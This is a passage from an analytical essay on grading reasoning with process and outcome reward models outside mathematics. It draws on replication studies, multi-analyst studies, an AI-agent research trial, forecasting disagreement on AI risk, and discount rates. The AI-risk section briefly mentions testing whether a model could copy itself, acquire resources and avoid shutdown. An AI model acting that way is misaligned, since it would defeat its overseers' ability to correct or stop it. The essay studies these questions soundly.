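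Lightman and colleagues use the product because they define a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct. This is the right measure if the conclusion depends on every step. If it doesn't, the analyst could raise the score by concealing evidence, since deleting the survey would raise it from 0.21 to 0.69. The product also falls as an argument gets longer. The geometric mean corrects for the number of steps, so 20 steps at 0.99 each score 0.99 instead of 0.82. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules on problems with images and found that the geometric mean was best or nearly best.

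The minimum also treats every step as essential but ignores how many steps are weak. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that the average did slightly better than the minimum in its own tests on mathematics. It still uses the minimum, because a single error invalidates a whole proof. That reason is sensible for proofs but doesn't apply to the speed-limit argument.

Using only the last step's score makes sense if that score already reflects everything before it, and whether it does depends on the training labels. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) found that, for a PRM trained on soft rollout labels, using the last step's score worked better than taking the minimum or product of all the step scores, and noted that this amounts to using the PRM as an ORM. According to *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024),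 the last step's score works much worse for PRMs trained on human step labels, which judge the step itself rather than where it leads.

The average gives all steps equal weight and lets strong ones make up for weak ones, so padding can raise a proof's score. Adding ten true but irrelevant statements, each scoring 0.99, to the flawed proof would raise its average from 0.75 to 0.92. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) also tried the maximum, on the idea that one decisive step might be enough. Some scientific cases resemble this, as when one large, careful trial outweighs a dozen poor ones, but the maximum would give the flawed proof a score of 0.99.

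None of these rules accounts for how much the conclusion depends on each step. Suppose the survey were excellent, at 0.90, and the comparison with similar roads were poor, at 0.30. The argument would be much weaker, because injuries might have fallen everywhere that year. All four rules would still give the same results unless the verifier also lowered its score for the last step.

In practice, a PRM's scores may not measure what the rule requires. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* found that in existing PRMs the lowest score often falls on the step that states the final answer. Taking the minimum then partly means judging the answer. The product and the minimum are still common, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses one or the other for every PRM it compares.

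### Ten studies with a shared assumption

Some errors are in how the steps relate to each other, and no rule for combining step scores can find them. Suppose ten laboratories each test a new food additive on rats. Each study is certain to come out favourable if the additive is safe for people, and has a 50% chance of doing so if it is unsafe. An overseer starts from even odds that the additive is safe, and all ten studies come out favourable.

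If the studies are independent, an unsafe additive passes all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. A safe one always passes. The chance that the additive is unsafe is therefore

(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) = 1/1,025, or about 0.1%.

But all ten laboratories assume that rats break down the additive in the same way as people. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is false, and that if it is, all ten studies come out favourable regardless. An unsafe additive now passes all ten with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024, or about 0.101. The chance that it is unsafe becomes

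0.101 / (1 + 0.101), or about 9%.

The risk is about 90 times higher, yet every laboratory may have done its work properly and reported it accurately. A PRM could correctly give each study a score of 0.99. The error comes from counting the ten results as ten separate pieces of evidence, so no single step contains it.

More rat studies would hardly reduce the risk. With 100 favourable results instead of ten, it would still be 9.1%. One favourable study that didn't rely on the assumption, and was otherwise no better than the rest, would lower it from 9.2% to 4.8%.

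The 10% is a judgement, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. At 1%, the risk is still 1.1%, about 11 times the result of the calculation that assumes independence. A reviewer could also require the analyst to write "these studies are independent" as a step so the verifier could score it, but somebody would still have to think of how the studies might fail together.

Steps in a proof can also share an assumption. Ten steps may all depend on the same lemma, and if it is false, they all fail. But a complete proof includes the lemma, so a reader can find it and check it once, whereas the ten laboratories may never mention their shared assumption about how rats break down the additive.

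### Four kinds of verifier in 14 domains

If support works differently outside mathematics, scoring step by step should lose some of its advantage there. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained discriminative and generative versions of both ORMs and PRMs and compared the four under the same conditions. A discriminative verifier outputs a score directly, while a generative one writes a critique of the solution before giving a verdict. For the generative verifiers, the researchers averaged the probability of approval over 10 or 16 critiques.

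In mathematics, they trained the reward models on the human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as in earlier work. Both generative models beat the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM.

The wider test used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 domains, including law, history, philosophy, health and engineering. It used 5,750 questions for training and 2,063 for testing. A language model labelled the steps of the training solutions, as in the earlier work of Zeng and colleagues. Five models wrote solutions to the test questions, including the one that wrote the training solutions and the one that labelled them. For each question, the verifier picked the best of 16 solutions by the same model. The table gives the percentage of picks with the right answer.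 Majority voting, which uses no verifier, picks the most common answer.

| Model writing the solutions | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
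| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The generative ORM performed best every time. The discriminative PRM no longer had an advantage and performed about as well as the discriminative ORM. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive, which fits the results when there were few solutions to choose from. With four solutions, it trailed the two discriminative verifiers by one to two points on average. But with 16, all three scored about 65.5%, while the generative ORM scored 69.2%.

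Lee and colleagues also tried all four aggregation rules with the discriminative PRM. With 16 solutions, the average did worse than the minimum for all five models, by 0.3 to 2.5 points. The average might have been expected to do well if arguments outside mathematics were mostly cumulative, but many of these questions may still call for chains of reasoning, since each has one right option and supplies the facts needed to find it. In one law question, a shopper fails to warn a stranger that a display case is about to fall on her. The shopper has no duty to act, because the general rule imposes none and the question mentions no special relationship that would create an exception. A lawyer with a real client would have to find out whether such a relationship existed.

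PRM training normally treats every step after the first wrong one as wrong. Lee and colleagues tested this assumption on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with human step labels. In 15.3% of the solutions, at least one step was wrong but the final answer was right. Both kinds of PRM did particularly badly at recognising these answers as right. Larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones, while larger ORMs did better. The ORMs' performance dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so they were not simply recalling answers.

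The test counts a solution as correct whenever its final answer is correct, so some of these solutions may have reached the answer by luck rather than by recovering from an error. A PRM that rejected the nonsensical solution to Tyrion's mask problem would score lower on this test, even though it would be right about the reasoning.

Lee and colleagues grouped the MMLU-Pro solutions by number of steps, from one or two up to 162. As the solutions got longer, the PRMs became considerably worse than the ORMs at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across domains, they also correlated the average number of steps with the improvement over majority voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, 0.40 for the generative ORM, and −0.06 for the discriminative PRM.

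They also give a mathematical argument. Let Δ be the gap between the logarithm of the discriminative PRM's score and the logarithm of the true probability that the solution is right. Let T be the number of steps. Each step adds some error, with an average variance of at least σ². Errors up to k steps apart can partly cancel, by an amount that ρ limits. Then

E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ)T

As long as σ² is greater than 2kρ, this minimum error grows in proportion to length, so a 20-step solution has four times the minimum of a five-step one. For ORMs, the error has a ceiling that doesn't depend on length, but this follows directly from assuming that the variance of an ORM's error has such a ceiling. The argument also applies to multiplied step scores, whereas the discriminative PRM in the main experiments used the lowest one. And it depends on the assumption that a right final step means all earlier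 steps were right, which excludes the recoveries in the ProcessBench test.

Lee and colleagues also flipped some of the human step labels in the mathematics data at random and retrained the PRMs. The discriminative PRM got much worse, but the generative PRM held up well. They attribute the generative PRM's trouble outside mathematics to how they chose its training critiques. They kept a critique only if its step verdicts matched the labels, which happened less often for long solutions. They kept only 28% of the generative PRM's critiques (13.5% in engineering), compared with 51% of the generative ORM's. The generative PRM therefore trained on shorter solutions than those in the test.

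### Structure or noisy labels

The recovery result is the best evidence here for a structural explanation. Human annotators labelled those steps, so a labelling model's errors can't explain it. It shows that treating the first error as fatal is too strict for predicting the final answer. But the test covers only mathematics, so it can't show that this assumption fails more often in law or medicine. The length result covers all 14 domains and also supports a structural explanation, but noisy labels could explain it too, because a PRM trained on them might make more mistakes as the number of steps grows.

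Label noise could explain the loss of the discriminative PRM's advantage outside mathematics at least as well. When Lee and colleagues moved from mathematics to the 14 domains, they also switched from human step labels to a model's labels, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. The labelling instructions may also have added bias, because the model had to mark a step as bad if confirming it would take extensive effort, even if the step was true. A step that relies on an obscure legal precedent could be marked bad for that reason alone.

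Lee and colleagues had a second model relabel the steps, which replaced about 60% of the labels. With 16 solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, the discriminative PRM improved by only one point, from 65.6% to 66.6%. Relaxing the filter on critiques reduced the generative PRM's length mismatch by about a third, but its accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. Noise and length mismatch may therefore explain less than the noise test suggests, although the second model's labels could have been noisy too. Human step labels for the law or health questions would be a better test, because they would change the domain without changing the kind of labeller.

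The generative ORM also had the advantage of training labels that came from the answer key. For questions without answer keys, an overseer would have to rely on an ORM trained on other questions.

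## Empirical uncertainty in scientific reasoning

Developers who train an outcome reward model (ORM) on answer keys treat a right answer as a sign of good reasoning. The sign is weaker in science, where both careful and careless arguments can reach true or false conclusions.

In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus strayed slightly from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed the theory was right and that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and he calculated where to look. Observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and in 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time closer to the Sun. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way both times, but an outcome label would mark one argument correct and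 the other incorrect.

Bad reasoning can also be lucky. A researcher who keeps dropping participants until the result looks impressive may still be studying a real effect.

How much an overseer can learn from an outcome depends on how often good and bad arguments reach correct conclusions. In the invented figures below, half the arguments are careful and half are careless.

| Field | Careful arguments that are right | Careless arguments that are right | Chance an argument was careful if right | Chance it was careful if wrong |
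|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98% | 20% | 83% | 2% |
| Empirical science | 70% | 50% | 58% | 38% |

In the mathematics row, a wrong answer almost proves that the reasoning was careless. In the science row, a single outcome moves the overseer's estimate only from 50% to 58% or 38%, so it barely helps the overseer judge the reasoning.

### Chance and underdetermination

Careful work can reach a wrong conclusion by chance. If 100 laboratories test a useless drug and each accepts a 5% risk of a false positive, about five will report that the drug works, even if none made a mistake. Repeating the study on new patients usually reveals the error. Quadrupling the number of patients also halves the typical error in an estimate.

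Philosophers call it underdetermination when several hypotheses fit the same data. A larger sample doesn't help researchers choose between them. Suppose students who sleep longer get better marks. Sleep may improve learning, or organised students may both go to bed on time and study more. Both explanations would fit a survey of 100,000 students as well as they fit a survey of 100. To separate them, researchers need a different kind of evidence, such as an experiment that changes how long students sleep.

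The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. They test it together with assumptions about their instruments, the conditions and the rest of their theory, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. When astronomers mispredicted the orbit of Uranus, the false assumption was that they knew all the planets. When they mispredicted Mercury's, the error was in Newton's theory. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further in 1951 and claimed that people can keep any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. Even if Quine's claim is too strong, scientists often have several reasonable explanations at a given moment and no data to choose between them.

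### One dataset, many analysts

Several projects have given many research teams the same data and the same question, so any disagreement must come from how the teams analysed and interpreted the data. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many analysts, one data set*, asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts, whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect against dark-skinned players and nine did not. Peer ratings of analysis quality did not explain the spread.

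Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran a similar project on brain imaging in 2020. They gave 70 teams scans of 108 people who had performed a task about risky decisions, and the teams answered nine yes-or-no questions, each about activity in one brain region (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*). *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that no two teams prepared the images in the same way, and that their choices affected both the results and the conclusions.

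In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which choices cause the disagreement. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Every team received the same survey data and immigration figures for 31 countries. The teams submitted their plans before running their analyses, and all who finished became co-authors whatever they found, so nobody had a reason to aim for a striking result.

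The teams produced 1,253 statistical models with numerical results. About a quarter showed a significant negative effect of immigration on support, 16.9% showed a significant positive effect, and the rest showed neither. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, found support for it in 23, and judged it untestable with the data in 12. Two conclusions drawn at random from the 89 would agree only 45% of the time.

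Breznau and colleagues then catalogued the decisions behind each model, such as which countries to include and how to measure support. The 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, together with the researchers' characteristics, left 95.2% of the variation in the numerical results unexplained. Neither expertise nor prior attitudes to immigration was significantly associated with a team's results. The share of a team's own tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions, so teams also drew different conclusions from similar numbers.

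Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. The data included two measures of immigration and six of policy support, covering areas from jobs to housing, and immigration might well affect support differently in each area. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that social scientists commonly start this way, with a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points seem right, since some of the teams' disagreement was about what the question meant, but a verifier would meet the same ambiguity in ordinary papers. The 95.2% figure is also a share of the variation and does not measure how large the variation was.

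Better practice could remove some of the disagreement. *One data set, many analysts* (Kummerfeld and Jones, 2023) identifies three pitfalls that contributed to the spread of results in studies like these and suggests ways to avoid them. The organisers may also have picked questions on which analysts were especially likely to disagree.

A larger project, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel et al., 2026), avoided that last problem by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind one claim from each study. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same numerical result as the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Published findings therefore hold up better under reanalysis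 than the immigration study alone would suggest.

All the analysts reached the original conclusion in only about a third of the studies, according to the Max Planck Institute's *Same Data, Different Results*, and experienced researchers diverged as often as others. If each reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five would have agreed in 22% of studies. The actual share was higher, which suggests that some studies are much more robust than others.

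These results are a problem for anyone writing an answer key for data analysis. If they use one competent team's conclusion as the key, a verifier trained on it will learn to mark other competent teams wrong. Asking experts to grade the reasoning instead may not help much, since the peer ratings in the red-card study did not explain the differences in results.

### Replications as labels

A replication tests the same claim on new data. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197.

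Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, widened the test to 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals, in fields from economics to education. The most common criterion for replication is a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, and 49.3% of the papers met it. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

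If a builder used such results as an answer key, labeling half the papers right and half wrong, the labels would depend on what counts as a successful replication. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure comes from pooling the old and new data, which favors the original finding. The lowest comes from checking whether the original effect falls inside the replication's margin of error, a test that a replication can fail by finding a larger effect.

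Chance affects the labels too. The replications had a median 99.6% probability of detecting an effect as large as the original one. For a correlation of 0.25, a study needs about 330 participants to reach that level. If the true correlation is 0.10, the same study will find a significant result only about 44% of the time, so more than half of such replications would count as failures even though the effect is real.

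The result of an experiment can depend heavily on which team runs it. *How strong is the rhythm of perception?* describes a replication of a hearing experiment by several teams, whose results varied so much that two teams working alone might have reached opposite conclusions.

Duhem's problem arises again when a replication fails, because the new study always differs from the old one in some way. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of the stimulus matter to the original claim. If the new study finds no effect, the claim may be false or the team may have chosen the wrong leader.

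People can still predict replication results fairly well. Both 2026 projects belonged to SCORE, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA funded partly to learn whether machines could assess the credibility of research. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports success rates of 76% and 78% for two methods of collecting human predictions, but none of three automated methods was consistently effective. SCORE began in 2019, so the automated result may not apply to current language models. The human results suggest that papers contain clues a verifier could learn, but it would then be predicting replication outcomes, which are noisy.

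### The cost of noisy outcomes

In forecasting, the effect of this noise can be calculated. Suppose that events of some kind happen 70% of the time. One forecaster always gives them a probability of 0.7, and another always says 0.6. An overseer who doesn't know the true rate scores each forecast by squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

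| Outcome | How often | Error of the 0.7 forecast | Error of the 0.6 forecast | Advantage of the 0.7 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Event does not happen | 30% | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

The better forecaster's average advantage is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question. The advantage on a single question varies far more than that, with a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. Over n independent questions, the expected total advantage is 0.01n and its standard deviation is 0.092√n. For the total to reach two standard deviations,

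0.01n = 2 × 0.092 × √n

which gives n of about 340. With only 20 questions, the worse forecaster has a 23% chance of being ahead and a 16% chance of a tie.

The number of questions needed rises quickly as the difference shrinks. Telling 0.7 from 0.65 takes about 1,340, four times as many as a difference twice that size. If the outcomes are correlated, as votes in neighbouring districts are, the overseer needs even more.

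A single counterexample can disprove a mathematical claim, though finding one can take years. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but the claim that it is always prime fails at n = 40, where it equals 1,681, or 41 × 41. By contrast, a single surprising observation seldom disproves a scientific claim, because a bad measurement or a false background assumption might explain it.

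### What noise does to outcome and rollout labels

An ORM doesn't need perfect labels, because random errors tend to cancel over a large training set. If careful studies hold up 70% of the time and careless ones 50%, as in the invented figures above, a developer needs about 46 outcomes of each kind to separate them by two standard errors. With the mathematics figures, a handful is enough. A real verifier must also learn which features make a study careful, which takes many more outcomes.

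Scientific labels are also much scarcer than mathematical ones. SCORE involved 865 researchers, and its replication project covered 164 papers, whereas Lightman and colleagues drew their step labels from 12,000 mathematics problems.

Rollout labels can hide the noise in the answer key. Suppose an argument concerns whether a therapy works, the key is the result of a single replication, and seven of eight completions from one step conclude that the therapy works. If the replication succeeded, the step gets a soft label of 7/8, or 0.875. If it failed by chance, the same step gets 0.125. Running 800 completions would measure more precisely how often the step leads to each conclusion, but the label would still depend on the same replication. The hard label is 1 if any completion matches the key, so it would be 1 in both cases and carry no information about the step.

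A developer could reduce this problem by asking the verifier for probabilities and scoring them by squared error. Over many questions, this favours a verifier that gives 70% to claims that hold up 70% of the time. It avoids treating every unlucky prediction as bad reasoning, but it requires as many resolved questions as calculated above.

As with the ten rat studies, adding more results doesn't remove an error they all share. Suppose every replication of the sleep study were another survey, and the real cause of better marks was how organised the students were. A verifier trained on the results would still learn, with growing confidence, to approve the claim that sleep improves marks.

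### AI agents on unpublished research questions

Some research has no outcome to compare with, so developers depend on expert judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it handles well. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credits for experiments. Researchers from the original teams then graded the results in the role of conference reviewers.

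The agents did all the engineering. They rented and repaired computing systems, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. The reviewers still gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. They objected to the choice of data and experiments, the lack of a new contribution and the unclear writing.

On the question about tables, the agent tested six signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". A program could confirm that the agent's code ran and that its figures were reproducible, but neither check would show that six failures are weak evidence about every possible signal. Nguyen's objection would hold even if the agent's conclusion were true.

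The agents also had AI reviewers, so the study is a small test of verifiers. One reviewer read only the finished paper and a conference review form. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the human experts' criticisms, including the point about the six ideas. But it was too lenient, usually giving a weak reject to papers that the experts rejected outright, and it listed the most serious faults alongside minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

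Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't establish the AI reviewer's accuracy, because both papers it reviewed were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have got both verdicts right. Testing whether this one can recognise good research would require giving it good papers too.

The study has other limits. It covers two questions, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Six days was also much less time than the months the original authors had spent. Some of the core team had already argued publicly that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to come soon, which the study discloses as a possible source of bias. A second run on the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had many of the same faults.

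Blind review would remove some of these biases but add noise. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A verifier trained on one committee's decisions would therefore learn partly from chance outcomes.

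### Which sciences correct themselves

One reply is that nobody should expect a single study to settle anything, because science corrects itself through repeated testing. Brian Nosek, who helped lead the 2015 replications, argued this when they came out. The Psychologist reported that he saw the project itself as an example of self-correction, since researchers had volunteered their time to check their own field. On this view, a developer should train verifiers on claims that have survived many tests and ignore the noise in individual results.

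The reply works best where researchers can run a new experiment cheaply, control the conditions and measure the same thing by different methods. Much of laboratory physics and chemistry is like this, and so are simple psychology experiments. Repeats reduce chance error, and different methods are unlikely to share the same false assumption. Errors may still be common. When Nosek and a group of cancer biologists repeated 50 laboratory experiments, fewer than half of the results held up, according to The New York Times (2026). But these failures came to light because other people could repeat the experiments.

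It works less well where researchers must observe events they can't repeat. Breznau's teams had 31 countries and at most five waves of surveys, and nobody can produce a second set of countries with different levels of immigration. Aczel and colleagues' reanalyses also found observational studies less robust than experiments. But in the 2026 replications, tests that used existing data from another source succeeded about as often as tests that collected new data.

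Even in suitable fields, someone has to repeat the studies. Of 1,500 papers eligible for the 2026 replications, teams completed work on 164. Psychology supplied about a quarter of the eligible papers but more than a third of the completed ones, while education's share shrank. In the 2015 project, the studies that no team took on often required expensive equipment or unusual participants, such as macaques or people with autism. Well-tested claims are therefore another selected sample, in which easily repeated studies are overrepresented. An overseer may also have to decide before the replications are finished, and how much evidence is enough then depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do.

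Repeated testing is also a better way to grade claims than arguments. After more than a century of observation, astronomers know that Neptune exists and that the matter Le Verrier proposed near the Sun does not. A developer could label both claims with complete confidence, but a verifier trained on those labels would still learn to approve one of Le Verrier's arguments and reject the other, even though the two arguments use nearly the same reasoning.

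## Contested premises and value judgements in policy

Astronomers could settle both of Le Verrier's claims by observation, but many policy questions stay open even after everyone has examined the evidence, because the people answering them start from different premises.

A mathematics problem includes its premises, so everyone who solves x² = 3x starts from the same equation and the same rules of algebra. Suppose instead that a government asks its analysts whether to spend $30 billion on sea defences that would prevent $1 trillion of flood damage in 100 years' time. The analysts have to assume how much richer the country will be by then and decide how much a loss in a century should count against a cost today, because the question specifies neither.

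Two of them write memos. They agree on the cost and the damage, and neither makes an arithmetic mistake. The first thinks harm to people in the next century matters almost as much as harm now, and recommends building. The second gives distant harm much less weight, and recommends keeping the money.

A verifier that grades only whether the conclusion follows from the premises will pass both memos, although the government can't act on both. If it grades the conclusions instead, it must fail one memo, and that grade favours one view of how much the next century matters. The developers may never have chosen that view, since the verifier could have learned it from the memos that annotators happened to approve.

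*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) contrasts the "tame" problems that science handles well with the "wicked" problems of social policy. Nobody can state a wicked problem definitively, because any description already points to a solution. A city that attributes homelessness to a housing shortage will build flats, while one that attributes it to addiction will fund clinics. Rittel and Webber add that a society with many values has no objective definition of fairness. They conclude that solutions to wicked problems are better or worse, not true or false, and that people with different interests will rank them differently.

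A verifier can still check a lot in a policy memo. If one sea wall costs more than another, protects fewer people and has no other advantage, it is the worse choice whatever anyone thinks about future generations. Policy memos also contain many ordinary factual claims, some of them false. The dilemma arises when the options trade one good thing against another, or when the facts depend on a premise that nobody can yet test.

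### Forecasters who understood each other and still disagreed

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, examines why informed people disagree so much about the dangers of AI. It describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what divides them. The 22 participants estimated the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

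Eleven participants were sceptics. Nine were superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, and two were experts in the field. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists who were concerned about the risk. The project lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side in which the pair had to summarise each other's views.

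The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The arguments contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three gave the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public as their reason.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other side's best arguments in much the same terms as that side did. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of it either. The participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", which are questions whose answers might change people's forecasts. Most would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would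 narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average.

The groups were much closer on some larger questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI will outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a severe outcome over the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. But they disagreed about how soon AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

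Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to general views about the world. The sceptics assumed that things usually change slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that humans will survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

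An example shows why a verifier would struggle here. Suppose two forecasters agree that a catastrophe requires five events in sequence. One gives each event a 25% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, and the other gives each a 75% chance.

0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1%

0.75⁵ ≈ 24%

The results are close to the two groups' starting medians. A PRM could confirm both multiplications and find no false step in either. Many of the concerned participants would also object to the set-up, because they think survival is what requires many things to go right. Someone with that view would instead multiply the chances of safety at each step, and get a high risk even though each step looks fairly safe.

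The study was small, and the researchers chose people because they disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of the concerned participants. The forecasts date from the weeks after GPT-4 came out, and the participants may think differently now. Arithmetic also explains some of the sceptics' stubbornness, because someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher.

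Other adversarial collaborations have changed more minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One respondent said the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. These scholars could run studies together and look at the results, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe in 2100.

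### The discount rate

The forecasters were arguing about a fact. The probability of catastrophe may be hard to estimate, but the catastrophe will eventually either happen or not. The analysts who disagree about the sea defences, by contrast, could agree on every fact about the next century and still reach opposite conclusions.

Economists compare costs and benefits at different dates by discounting, which means reducing a future sum by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a rate r, damage D that occurs in t years counts today as

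D / (1 + r)ᵗ

A common way to choose r goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey, who worked on how much a nation should save in the 1920s. The Ramsey formula is

r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is the rate at which people's welfare counts for less simply because they live later. The second term reflects the expectation that later generations will be richer. Consumption per person grows at rate g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

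In 2006, Nicholas Stern's review of climate change for the British government used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of about 1.3% a year, which gives a rate of 1.4%. The American economist William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 1.45 in the 2013 and 2016 versions of his climate model, DICE. With growth of about 1.9% a year, that gives a rate of roughly 4.3%.

A trillion dollars of damage in 100 years is worth about $249 billion today at a discount rate of 1.4%, and about $15 billion at 4.3%. The first analyst would therefore pay $30 billion to prevent it, and the second would refuse. Replacing Stern's figures with Nordhaus's one at a time shows where the difference comes from.

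| Assumptions | δ | η | g | Rate | $1 trillion in 100 years is worth today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| With Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63 billion |
| With his η as well | 1.5% | 1.45 | 1.3% | 3.4% | $35 billion |
| With his growth rate as well | 1.5% | 1.45 | 1.9% | 4.3% | $15 billion |

Of the three parameters, only growth is a forecast that our descendants will be able to compare with the record. It accounts for a little more than a factor of two, while the other two together account for a factor of seven. Economic statistics from 2126 will not show, for example, whether people in 2026 should have cared about their great-grandchildren as much as about themselves.

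Stern argued that a person's date of birth is no reason to count their welfare for less. He kept δ slightly above zero only because some disaster might wipe out humanity before the benefits arrive. Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match the one implied by how people save and invest. His argument has practical force because a government that can invest $15 billion at 4.3% will have about a trillion dollars in 100 years. Spending $30 billion now to prevent a trillion dollars of damage in 100 years would therefore leave future people worse off than investing the $30 billion for them.

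Nordhaus's approach uses the return on investments, which anybody can look up, to answer a moral question. It assumes that somebody will set up the fund and that nobody will spend it along the way. It also assumes that today's investors should decide what we owe to people who can't yet buy or sell anything. A verifier could check a quoted rate of return against market data, but it could not use that data to justify letting the market decide.

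### What the US government has charged for carbon

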